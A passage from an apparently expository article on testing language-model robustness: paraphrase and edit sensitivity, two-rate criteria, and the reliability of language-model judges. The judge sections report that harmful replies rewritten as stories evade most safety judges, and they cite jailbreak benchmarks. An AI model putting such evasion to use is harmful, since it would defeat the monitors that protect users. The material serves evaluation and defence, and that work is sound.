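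Acharyya and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no fixed margin for the change. The tester collects wordings that should be interchangeable, estimates the share of "yes" answers for each, and checks whether the new wording is further from all of them than chance would explain. This shows whether a perturbation is unusual, but not whether its effect is acceptable. For example, if these wordings already include paraphrase A, another paraphrase with 15% wrong answers will pass.

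### Testing many perturbations at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of every 20 cases where nothing has changed. If none of the 68 perturbations in Tran's catalogue had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97%. In the persona study, the medical roles gave significant results in 7 of 36 tests across nine models, where chance alone would produce about two.

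Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. The correction lowers power, so with 20 perturbations, detecting a rise from 6% to 15% takes about 345 replies per wording instead of 180.

The correction also makes real faults harder to find if a developer treats "no significant change" as a pass. The kettle test has two paraphrases, so the cutoff becomes 0.025, and paraphrase A, with a p-value of 0.04, is no longer significant. Adding more harmless paraphrases would lower the cutoff further.

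With equivalence tests, a developer can claim that a system is robust to all 20 perturbations only if it passes all 20 tests, and adding another perturbation can only make that harder. The developer doesn't need to correct for multiple testing to make this claim, because if even one perturbation has too large an effect, the system's chance of passing that test, and therefore all 20, is at most 5%. A correction is necessary if the developer claims robustness only to the perturbations whose tests the system passed.

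### Whether variation between runs is itself a failure

Measuring the effect of a perturbation requires repeating a prompt, but researchers disagree about whether variation between runs is a lack of robustness. Potatmitis and colleagues treat this variation as separate from robustness, because a system can handle paraphrases well and still answer the same prompt inconsistently, or the reverse. For example, a chatbot that is wrong in 30% of runs under every wording is inconsistent but insensitive to paraphrase. Another that always answers the original question correctly and always gets paraphrase A wrong is sensitive to paraphrase, even though its answers don't vary between runs.

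Robustness arguably covers both changes in a prompt's wording and changes in server conditions. The ISO/IEC definition requires a system to maintain its performance "under any circumstances", which include a busy server. The Feynman replies differed because other people's requests changed the batch size, which is a perturbation even though it happens outside the prompt. A customer who gets a wrong answer also has no reason to care whether the wording or the server caused it.

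Variation is sometimes desirable. Someone who asks twice for uses for a plastic bottle probably wants new ideas the second time. A definition of robustness that counted all variation as failure would again require identical outputs.

It makes more sense to measure the two separately and to judge variation between runs by how many replies are unacceptable. The six wrong answers in 100 to the original kettle question are a fault even though no perturbation caused them, and only an absolute limit on wrong answers will detect them.

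## When the answer should change

A real change in the output isn't necessarily a fault. If a shop doesn't accept returns of opened kettles, a chatbot that says yes to a return should switch to no when the customer mentions having opened the kettle. A chatbot that replied to every question with "Please see our returns policy" would be perfectly invariant but useless to customers.

Developers improve what they measure, so if they train and select models using only perturbations that leave the right answer unchanged, the models may learn to ignore important changes as well. This is an objection to people who defend using only these perturbations in invariance tests by saying that a separate test can cover the others. Researchers first found evidence of the problem in image classifiers.

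### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that classifiers are too sensitive to changes that don't matter and also too invariant to changes that do. If an oracle $o$ gives the true class of an image $x$, then a change Δ is

$$\text{a nuisance if } o(x + \Delta) = o(x), \qquad \text{semantic if } o(x + \Delta) \ne o(x)$$

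Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. The network turns an image into a long list of numbers and uses only some of them, the class scores, to choose a label. They combined the class scores of one image with the unused numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. They attributed this to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding some features that predict the label but not for using all of them.

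Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that making a classifier provably robust can make it worse at changing its answer when it should. They took a classifier of handwritten digits that provably kept the correct label for 87% of the test images, however an attacker changed the pixels, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered digits within that limit so that people would read them as different digits. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original label even when the correct label had changed. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.

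A model that meets a small distance limit can still fail on larger changes that don't matter, but a large limit permits some changes that alter the true class, and a model that meets the requirement must get those wrong. A better measure of distance would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image by copying the label of the nearest known example.

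Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same trade-off in text. They call a model fickle if it changes its output when it shouldn't and obstinate if it doesn't change its output when it should. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Training the language model BERT on sentences with random synonym swaps cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%, but that of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%.

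The trade-off can be avoided. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on both kinds of edit, antonym attacks succeeded about 35% of the time and synonym attacks about 26%, both lower than after ordinary training. However, the test used the same kinds of word swap as the training, so the model may not have become better at detecting other changes in meaning.

### A criterion with two rates

These results suggest testing a generator with two sets of edits. A control edit should leave the answer unchanged, and a target edit should change it. Let $C$ and $T$ be the two sets, and let $h(x, x')$ be 1 if the tester detects a change in the output between $x$ and $x'$, and 0 otherwise. The criterion is

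$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} h(x, x') \le a, \qquad \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x' \in T} h(x, x') \ge b$$

where $a$ is the highest acceptable rate of change under control edits and $b$ the lowest acceptable rate under target edits. The chatbot that always points to the returns policy scores 0% on both and fails the second condition. One that picks "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin gives a different answer about half the time under either kind of edit, so it fails the first condition if $a$ is small.

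| Edit to the kettle question | Type | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Reword it | Control | As before |
| Change "20 days" to "25 days" | Control | As before |
| Change "20 days" to "40 days" | Target | No |
| Change "unopened" to "opened" | Target | No |
| Delete "unopened" | Target | Ask whether the customer has opened it |

An edit's type depends on the shop's policy as well as the text. Changing 20 days to 25 alters a fact, but it is a control edit because both are within the 30-day limit. If the shop extended the limit to 60 days, changing 20 to 40 would also be a control edit.

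A detected change also may not be the right one. Suppose "opened" raises the share of "No" from 6% to 50%. The tester will detect a change, but half the customers will still get the wrong answer. A directional relation that only requires "No" to become more common would also miss this failure. The tester therefore also needs a minimum pass rate for the new answer, which requires knowing what that answer should be.

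A single rate for all target edits can hide large differences between them. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) tested nine models that score how well a caption fits an image. One version of CLIP, a widely used model, preferred the original caption 96% of the time when the altered one named the wrong object, but only 67% of the time when it gave the wrong number. A chatbot could similarly change its answer for "opened" but not for "40 days". Some models did badly with both paraphrases and altered captions. The smallest version of another model, SigLIP, reacted about seven times as strongly to paraphrases as that version of CLIP did, and it preferred the altered caption slightly more often than the original.

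### Choosing a model from a trade-off curve

Rauba and colleagues applied the two rates to medical advice. In their prompts, they described a patient's age, weight, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes, and asked for recommendations on heart disease under the guidelines of NICE, the body that issues health guidance in England. Control edits changed the patient's name or another detail that should not affect the recommendations. Target edits changed cholesterol or diabetes status enough to move the patient into a different risk level.

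For each edit, they ran their permutation test and recorded a change if the p-value was below a cutoff. The share of control edits with a recorded change is the false alarm rate, and the share of target edits with one is the detection rate. Raising the cutoff raises both rates, so moving it from 0 to 1 traces a curve. The area under the curve is 1 if the model separates the two kinds of edit perfectly and 0.5 if it doesn't separate them at all, as with a model that has one fixed answer.

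If two models' curves cross, neither model is better at every false alarm rate. In this study, Phi-3 had the highest detection rate when the tester allowed 1% false alarms, and Mistral 7B had the highest at 5%. Suppose model A detects 40% of target edits at 1% false alarms, and model B detects 70% at 5%. Among 1,000 pairs of patients, 900 of which differ only in irrelevant ways, switching from A to B would cause 36 more unwarranted changes in advice and 30 fewer missed changes. A hospital whose doctors review every recommendation might accept that exchange, while a service that sends advice directly to patients might not.

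The curve depends on how many replies the tester collects as well as on the model. The method also gives full credit to a model that responds to higher cholesterol with *less* cautious advice, because it checks only whether the recommendations changed. Rauba and colleagues recommend using the area only to compare models on the same set of edits, which the tester has to sort into control and target beforehand.

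### How well models tell the edits apart

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) altered 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews, in up to ten cumulative steps. One series of edits deleted more and more of the text, another changed a pivotal word at each step, such as "max" to "min", and a third replaced ordinary words with obscure technical ones. Six models produced 11,853 programs, and Ismailov and Asanova ran each against the tests for the *original* problem.

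In the deletion series, programs still passed in 85% of cases, even though most of the prompt was eventually deleted. Ismailov and Asanova count a program as reacting to a change in pivotal words if it fails the original tests, and only 54% of programs did. Both figures come from three of the six models, because the three "reasoning" versions ran only on prompts with disguised function names. On those prompts, they were no better at reacting to a changed word.

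Memorisation is a likely explanation for much of this. LeetCode problems and their solutions are widely available online, and a function name can be enough to identify one. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral word, the pass rate fell to 65% in the deletion series and from 46% to 34% in the changed-word series. Recognising a famous problem from a fragment is different from ignoring the text, and the results may not carry over to a new question from a customer.

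The 54% is also hard to interpret. It averages over prompts with one to ten altered words. A program counts as reacting if it fails the old tests for any reason, including an ordinary bug, and the models failed 8% to 15% of the unaltered problems. If 12% of the programs would have failed anyway, only about 48% of the rest reacted. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered problems, and some may still have had the original solution, which would make the 54% too low. Tests written for each altered problem would resolve both uncertainties.

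It is also unclear what the models should have done when text was deleted. Ismailov and Asanova describe deletion in one place as harmless noise and in another as a reason to fail. A person who received a fragment of a problem might ask for the rest, but the models could not reasonably ask because the prompt required a Python program.

Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *One Word, Different Action*. They recorded 85 situations with a real robot and, for each one, gave four text-only language models a fixed list of objects or actions to choose from. Every instruction had one correct choice. Invariance is the share of reworded pairs in which the model chose correctly both times. Sensitivity is the same share for pairs in which the task changed.

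| Model | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.961 | 0.843 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.814 | 0.667 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.755 | 0.696 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.657 | 0.471 |

All four models did better at keeping a correct choice than at updating it. The scores match whole numbers out of 102, the number of instruction groups that combine several constraints. If those groups are the sample, the gap for Mistral is only six groups. A low sensitivity score doesn't prove that a model kept its old choice, since it may have switched to another wrong one.

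Much recent work tests only whether answers stay the same when irrelevant details change, not whether they change when they should. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. It then added irrelevant material, such as an emotional story or an unrelated chat, and compared the new lists with the originals using sentence embeddings. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models. The floor, measured by comparing lists for unrelated cases, was 0.57 to 0.69.

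Every edit in that study was a control edit, and Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model giving generic, template-like answers would look perfectly invariant. Their floor partly guards against this, because such a model would also give similar lists for unrelated cases and so score barely above its own floor. But telling unrelated cases apart is easy. A harder test would change one decisive fact, such as whether a patient consented, though embeddings are poor at detecting that kind of difference.

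### Edits that people classify differently

The kettle edits are easy to classify because the shop has a written rule. For many other edits, people disagree about whether the answer should change.

Most people would want a child and a doctor who ask the same question to get somewhat different replies. *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning* (2025) recommends plain terms and examples for patients, and professional terminology for clinicians. People disagree about how much the content should differ too. A chatbot usually can't check who is typing, so if a tester decides that it should give information about lethal doses to a user who says "I am a doctor", a model that gives it to anyone who types those words will pass.

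In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) told six models that the user was a teenager. All six gave unsuitable replies more often to requests for films and television than to requests about drugs, alcohol or sex, by 14.7 to 80 percentage points. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsuitable replies to 80% of the film and television requests, often by recommending titles rated for adults, and to none of the others. Five models gave unsuitable replies less often when asked for an "explicit" or "naughty" film, which suggests that they were reacting more to alarming words than to the user's age. Misra and colleagues note that the added word may also have changed the request itself.

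A language model judged which replies were unsuitable. In a check with three judges, the three agreed on 85.3% of replies. Some of the disagreement may be about values. Teenagers range in age from 13 to 19, and American cinemas let a 17-year-old see an R-rated film alone. Child-safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) stressed that often no single response suits every young person, and most wanted chatbots to ask about the situation before answering.

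People disagree more about whether the answer should change when the prompt changes a name, race or gender. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. They argue that some differences are correct. For example, a shop in the United States that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Each of their eight benchmarks has 1,000 questions that call for different treatment and 1,000 that call for equal treatment, so a model can't do well by always treating groups alike.

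Wang and colleagues also separate questions of fact from questions of value. Whether the law requires an exception for a hijab can be checked, but whether employers should make a special effort to recruit an underrepresented group depends on the principle one accepts. The experiments in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) specify in the prompt whether equal or differential treatment applies. This makes the right answer clearer to the tester, but someone still has to choose the principle before the model is deployed.

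Dialect raises a similar problem. If a customer asks about the kettle in Scots, the refund decision should not change, but people may disagree about whether the chatbot should reply in Scots, which could seem friendly or mocking. It helps to test the decision and the style separately. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) do something like this for race and gender. They separately score the substance of the advice, the ability it assumes in the reader, its tone, and unrequested remarks about the person's group.

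Users also object without giving a reason. If a customer adds "I'm sure you have to take it back" to a question about an opened kettle, no relevant fact has changed, so the answer should stay the same. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) applies this principle to economic analysis, where a model's estimate of how hospital mergers affect prices should not move toward the result a user seems to prefer when the data and the question stay the same. But an objection can be a good reason to check the answer, and a test that counts every reversal as a failure would penalise a chatbot for correcting a mistake. The tester should count reversals from right to wrong separately from reversals from wrong to right.

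When a request is ambiguous, the right response may be a question. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) argues that reliable reasoning requires both stability under rewording and refusing or flagging questions that have no answer. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians marked replies as problematic if, for example, the chatbot assumed that a patient with bleeding was still menstruating without asking about menopause.

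A full conditional answer can be just as good, and it exposes a flaw in the two-rate criterion. "You can return it within 30 days if it is unopened and you have the receipt" is correct for every version of the kettle question in the table. A chatbot that always gave this reply would never react to a target edit, but it wouldn't mislead anyone. The reply fails only if the shop expects the chatbot to apply the rule for the customer. Similarly, the advice that a baby under three months with a fever needs emergency care is correct whether or not the parent mentions the baby's age.

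### Who should classify the edits

How contested edits are classified can decide whether a chatbot passes. Suppose a tester tries a shop's chatbot on 40 undisputed control edits, 40 undisputed target edits and 20 contested edits. Its answer changes under 2 of the control edits, 34 of the target edits and 10 of the contested ones. The shop allows changes under at most 10% of control edits and requires them under at least 80% of target edits. The chatbot passes if the contested edits are left out, but fails if they all count as control edits (20% change) or all count as target edits (73% change).

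| Treatment of the contested edits | Changes under control edits | Changes under target edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5% | 85% | Pass |
| Count them as control edits | 20% | 85% | Fail |
| Count them as target edits | 5% | 73% | Fail |

Excluding the contested edits is not neutral here, because it is the only choice that lets the chatbot pass. Whoever classifies the edits could therefore improve a result by labeling the ones that hurt it as contested.

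If the model's developer decides when the answer should change, every product built on the model faces the same test and buyers can compare models. Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts under a policy they wrote with domain experts, and they describe the labels as contestable value judgments. A pair is "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if the response requires the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either is acceptable. Labelling a pair "dependent" requires citing the specific content that should differ, which gives critics something to dispute. The labels also affect training, because the method makes responses more similar only for pairs marked invariant. But a developer can't know each shop's returns policy, and it has an interest in labels that its model satisfies.

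A deployer such as the shop knows its own rules and can settle whether 40 days is too late. But it also has its own interests, and might want customers who mention a lawyer to get refunds that others don't. It could then classify that mention as a target edit. Nobody could compare results from different shops, either. Wang and colleagues accept this drawback for questions of value, letting users choose which of their eight benchmarks apply and advising against averaging the scores.

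The people affected know best which differences hurt them. Customers who write in a second language may notice that the chatbot questions them more, which the shop's manager may never see. But they will disagree, and a simple vote would let the majority decide how the chatbot should treat a minority's dialect. Giving the affected group more weight avoids that, though someone then has to decide who belongs to the group and who speaks for it. When the users are children, their parents may want a say as well.

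A standard could not list every edit for every product, but it could require the tester to classify the edits before seeing any results, give a reason for each label, and report both rates twice, counting the contested edits one way and then the other. It could also set the labels that the law determines, but those would apply only in one country and would go out of date. Wang and colleagues, for example, tie their legal questions to United States law as of 31 December 2024.

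## Who decides whether an output is acceptable

After classifying the edits, the tester still needs an oracle for the replies under all five definitions, although each definition requires a different decision.

| Definition | What the oracle has to decide |
|---|---|
| Maintained score | What mark a reply deserves |
| Unchanged meaning | Whether two replies say the same thing |
| Expected relations | Whether two replies are related as they should be |
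| Unbroken rules | Whether a reply breaks a rule |
| Bounded shift in the distribution | Which class a reply belongs to |

The last definition relies on the tester's judgment as well as statistics, because the result for paraphrase B depended on how the tester formed the classes. Metamorphic relations need no answer key, but a person or a model still has to compare free-text answers, as Terragni acknowledges.

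### Programs, people and language models

For free-form replies, the choice of oracle is between a program, a person and a language model judge.

| Oracle | Cost per reply | Coverage | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Almost nothing once written | Code, final answers, format | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form |
| Person | High | Almost anything a reader can recognise | Disagrees with other people, or lacks the expertise |
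| Language model judge | Low | Almost as broad as a person's | Reacts to style, to the wording of its instructions and to which model wrote the reply |

Human labels cost more than verdicts from a judge model, which affects how many a study collects. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) calibrated its automated grader on 859 human-labelled responses. Nine people labelled the first 40, and one person labelled the rest. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected 28,812 verdicts from a single judge model.

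Programs can check whether an output is acceptable for only a few open-ended tasks, so most testers now use judges. The reliability of a robustness test therefore often depends on how reliable its judge is.

### Three tasks for a judge

The easiest task is matching a reply to an answer key, as the judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* did. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a scale of 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match and 4 for an exact one. The judge marks each reply twice, with the order of the reply and the correct answer swapped the second time, because judges can favour a text for its position. The score is the average of the two marks divided by 4, so marks of 4 and 2 give 0.75.

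In a second task, the judge compares two outputs and decides which is better or whether they mean the same thing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early finding that strong judges agreed with human preferences between chat replies more than 80% of the time. It also lists known weaknesses, including judges' tendency to favour their own text.

Applying a rule is usually harder, because the judge has to interpret both the reply and the policy without a correct answer for comparison.

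An answer key helps judges, but it isn't enough to make them reliable. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with the official answers to legal questions agreed with people on 88.3% of replies. It erred mostly by being too strict. It rejected 15% of the replies that people accepted, often because they were vague, though correct, and accepted only 3% of those that people rejected.

*Climate Finance Bench* (2025) also gave its judges the correct answers, but their agreement with people ranged from 50% to 84%, depending on the judge and on whether an incomplete answer counted as a match. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), judges reached 72.3% accuracy without a reference answer and 77.7% with one method that used a reference. Agreement between judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4% with another reference-based method.

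### Near chance on hard cases

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much worse results when judges had to decide whether replies were harmful. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, to four open-weight models, both unaltered and with four published attack methods. People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the study counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. Four specialised safety judges then classified the same replies.

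For the main comparison, the researchers selected 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy ranged from about 51% to 59%. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the replies. For plain requests, one judge was right about 45% of the time on replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on replies from a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. Moving the judges' thresholds for "harmful" did not solve the problem, because their scores barely separated harmful replies from harmless ones.

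The study's main limitation is that people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People considered 5,205 of these (78%) harmless and 1,437 (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the two percentages. This filter removes most of the clear refusals, which are easy to classify. It also removes any harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, so the study cannot show how often the judges would catch harm among all replies.

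A judge can be near chance on such a sample and still be accurate overall. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are clear refusals and 100 are hard cases. A judge that is right on 99% of the refusals and 55% of the hard cases has an overall accuracy of 94.6%. Its measured accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether a study samples all the replies or only the hard cases.

This is one reason the results are compatible with the steadier scores in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where the judge had the correct answers and nobody had filtered out the easy replies. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had another reason to disagree with the judges, because they assessed whether the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. A judge that looked for usable instructions would be marked wrong when a model tried to comply but its instructions didn't work.

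Maple and colleagues report results between these extremes. Their grader, which combines several models and steps, missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Its accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of response, was therefore about 73%. They chose it as the best of several candidates and deliberately accepted more false alarms to keep the number of missed hazards low.

### Repeated verdicts and changes of style

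The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same reply. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three judges each graded answers to the chat questions in MT-Bench three times. The most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports that three scorings of the same output agreed in 68.6% of cases.

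Average scores vary less than single verdicts. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had one judge score 200 examples per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but that was still about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. In *ASSERT* (2026), a study of how measurement choices affect AI audits, repeating a fixed test changed the results by only a few points, and replacing the judge was the most consistent source of larger changes. A tester should therefore use the same judge for the original and the perturbed prompts.

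Repeating a judge's verdicts does not reveal errors that the judge makes every time. The two small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings.

A judge that reacts to style is a particular problem for robustness tests, because a perturbed prompt may change the style of the reply. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) rewrote model outputs as lists, news reports and stories, and had people label the new versions without seeing the judges' verdicts. The new labels matched the old ones in 99% to 100% of cases. But when the outputs were rewritten as stories, three of the four judges missed more of the harmful ones (by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points), and the fourth raised more false alarms.

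### When people disagree

Human raters don't provide a perfect standard either. The nine people who labelled the first 40 responses for Maple and colleagues had a reliability of 0.88 on whether a response broke the rules. Their reliability was lower on the two judgments behind that verdict, at 0.54 on whether the response made harmful behaviour seem acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help.

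Combining the labels of people who disagree can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose three people and a judge each classify a reply correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two people will agree on 68% of replies. The majority verdict is right about 90% of the time, so the judge will agree with it on about 74%. The judge then appears to outperform people, though it is exactly as accurate as each of them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that this kind of comparison often makes judges appear to match or surpass people. A fairer test would also compare each person with the combined verdict of the others.

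Judges may also be able to replace people on some texts but not others. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, found that its judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average. But when the standard was a single expert, the judge passed a statistical test for replacing a human grader on human-written solutions and failed it on model-written solutions, which are the ones a robustness tester needs to grade.

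### How judge error creates false results

Two rates describe the accuracy of a judge that looks for violations. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity $c$ is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. If $v$ is the true violation rate, the judge will report

$$r = s\,v + (1 - c)(1 - v)$$

The kettle chatbot gives a wrong answer in 6% of replies to the original question. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 correctly flags 4.8% of all replies and wrongly flags 4.7%, so the measured error rate is 9.5%. Suppose a paraphrase changes the style of the replies but not the rate of wrong answers, and the new style lowers the judge's specificity to 0.90. The measured error rate rises to 14.2%, and the chatbot seems to have a robustness problem.

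| Effect of the paraphrase | True rate (%) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | 6 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| Only the style changes | 6 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14.2 |
| More wrong answers | 15 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 16.3 |
| More wrong answers, and the judge misses more of them | 15 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 12.7 |

In the last row, sensitivity is lower by 0.24, the largest effect of style in *Know Thy Judge*. The paraphrase there more than doubles the wrong answers, yet the judge reports a lower violation rate for it than for a harmless paraphrase. Even a judge with constant accuracy understates real differences. In the third row, the true rate rises by 9 points but the reported rate rises by only 6.8.

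If the tester knows the judge's error rates, solving the equation for $v$ corrects the estimate:

$$v = \frac{r + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. To estimate $s$ and $c$, the tester needs replies that both people and the judge have labelled. The correction also assumes that each rate is the same in the labelled sample as in the test.

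A change of style can make that assumption false. With the correct specificity of 0.90, the formula turns the reported 14.2% back into 6%. If the tester instead uses the 0.95 measured on replies to the original question, the formula gives 12.3%, and the apparent increase grows from 4.7 points before the correction to 6.3 after it. The tester therefore needs human labels for replies to the original question and for replies to each kind of perturbed question.

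The benchmark by Maple and colleagues shows how far a grader's error rates can shift. Its grader flagged as unsafe 11.08% of responses to plain prompts and 18.65% of responses to attacks. The published calibration, based on 859 responses, found that the grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark responses even if all of them were safe. If the published figure means what it appears to mean, the grader must have raised far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than in calibration, so nobody can use the published rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues warn that the grader's error may differ between conditions and not cancel out.

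*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a shared correction made the result worse. The paper compares two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The same formula applies when comparing two wordings of a prompt.

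### How many labels the correction needs

Lee and colleagues also give the variance of the corrected estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat v) \approx \frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-v)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + v^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s + c - 1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of replies that only the judge has graded, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of acceptable and violating replies with human labels. Grading more replies with the judge reduces only the first term. A weak judge makes the denominator small, which increases the whole variance.

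Suppose people label 200 random replies to the original kettle question, and the judge grades an unlimited number. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, while the 200 human labels alone give a margin of 3.3 points. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. One of the seven was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

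A method called PPI++ makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the human average and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's average on all replies and its average on the labelled ones. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less informative. In the kettle example, this reduces the margin to about 2.6 points. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the gap, at about 14 points.

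The labels for PPI++ must also come from the condition the tester is measuring. At 200 labels per condition, testing the original prompts and all 68 perturbations in Tran's catalogue would take 13,800 human labels. A tester who can't collect that many has to test fewer perturbations or accept wider margins of error.

### Testing the judge

A judge is itself a generator, so the tester needs to know whether its verdicts are robust. Zhang wrote 12 versions of one judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had the judge grade the same replies with each version. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while the share for GPT-4.1 varied by only 2.1 percentage points. There were no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version's verdicts are right.

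If a second judge checks the first, the second needs checking too. But robustness is easier to define for a judge than for a chatbot. If the judge's only outputs are "violation" and "no violation", the local definition works again, and the tester can require the same verdict before and after a harmless change. The tester still has to measure accuracy, because a judge that always gives the same verdict would pass this test.

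Human-labelled samples end the regress most directly, because the tester decides to treat certain people's verdicts as final. Those people can still be wrong, but it is clear whose standard the test applies, and others can inspect and dispute the labels.

Metamorphic tests of the judge need fewer labels. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed the layout, wording or length of replies and checked whether the verdict stayed the same. They also rewrote some replies so that the verdict should flip. None of the four judges was reliable on every benchmark. Layout changes often reduced reliability more than paraphrases did, and yes-or-no verdicts were more reliable than scores from 1 to 6. Most tests used only ten examples, so comparisons between judges are rough.

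How a score should respond to a change in the output depends on what the judge measures. A change of layout shouldn't affect a score for factual accuracy, but it may reasonably affect a score for professionalism. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) therefore had an AI agent design separate tests for each kind of judge. One test adds belittling remarks without swear words to a neutral text and requires that the toxicity score not fall. Of 133 proposed groups of tests, 77 passed validation and 31 of those found a fault.

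The validation came from repeated verdicts by another language model, which would itself need validating. Ludwick and Hsiao note that human labels would give an independent estimate of that model's errors. They did check one set of results against a human-labelled benchmark, and their tests ranked 11 judges of factual accuracy in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\varphi$ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

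$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\varphi}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of items. The standard was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that people often interpret differently, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

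A panel can still do better than any of its members, as it did in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, even though its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. Adding a judge from a different model family helped more than giving an existing judge new instructions. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, however, the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so testers can't substitute agreement for labels.

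A narrower rule leaves the judge less to interpret. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that changes of tone barely affected most judges, and that a rule limited to the reply's content cut the worst judge's errors about tenfold. The subject of the rule also matters, since in Zhang's experiment rewording the instructions changed the harmful rate by up to 39.6 points for copyright requests but not at all for harassment.

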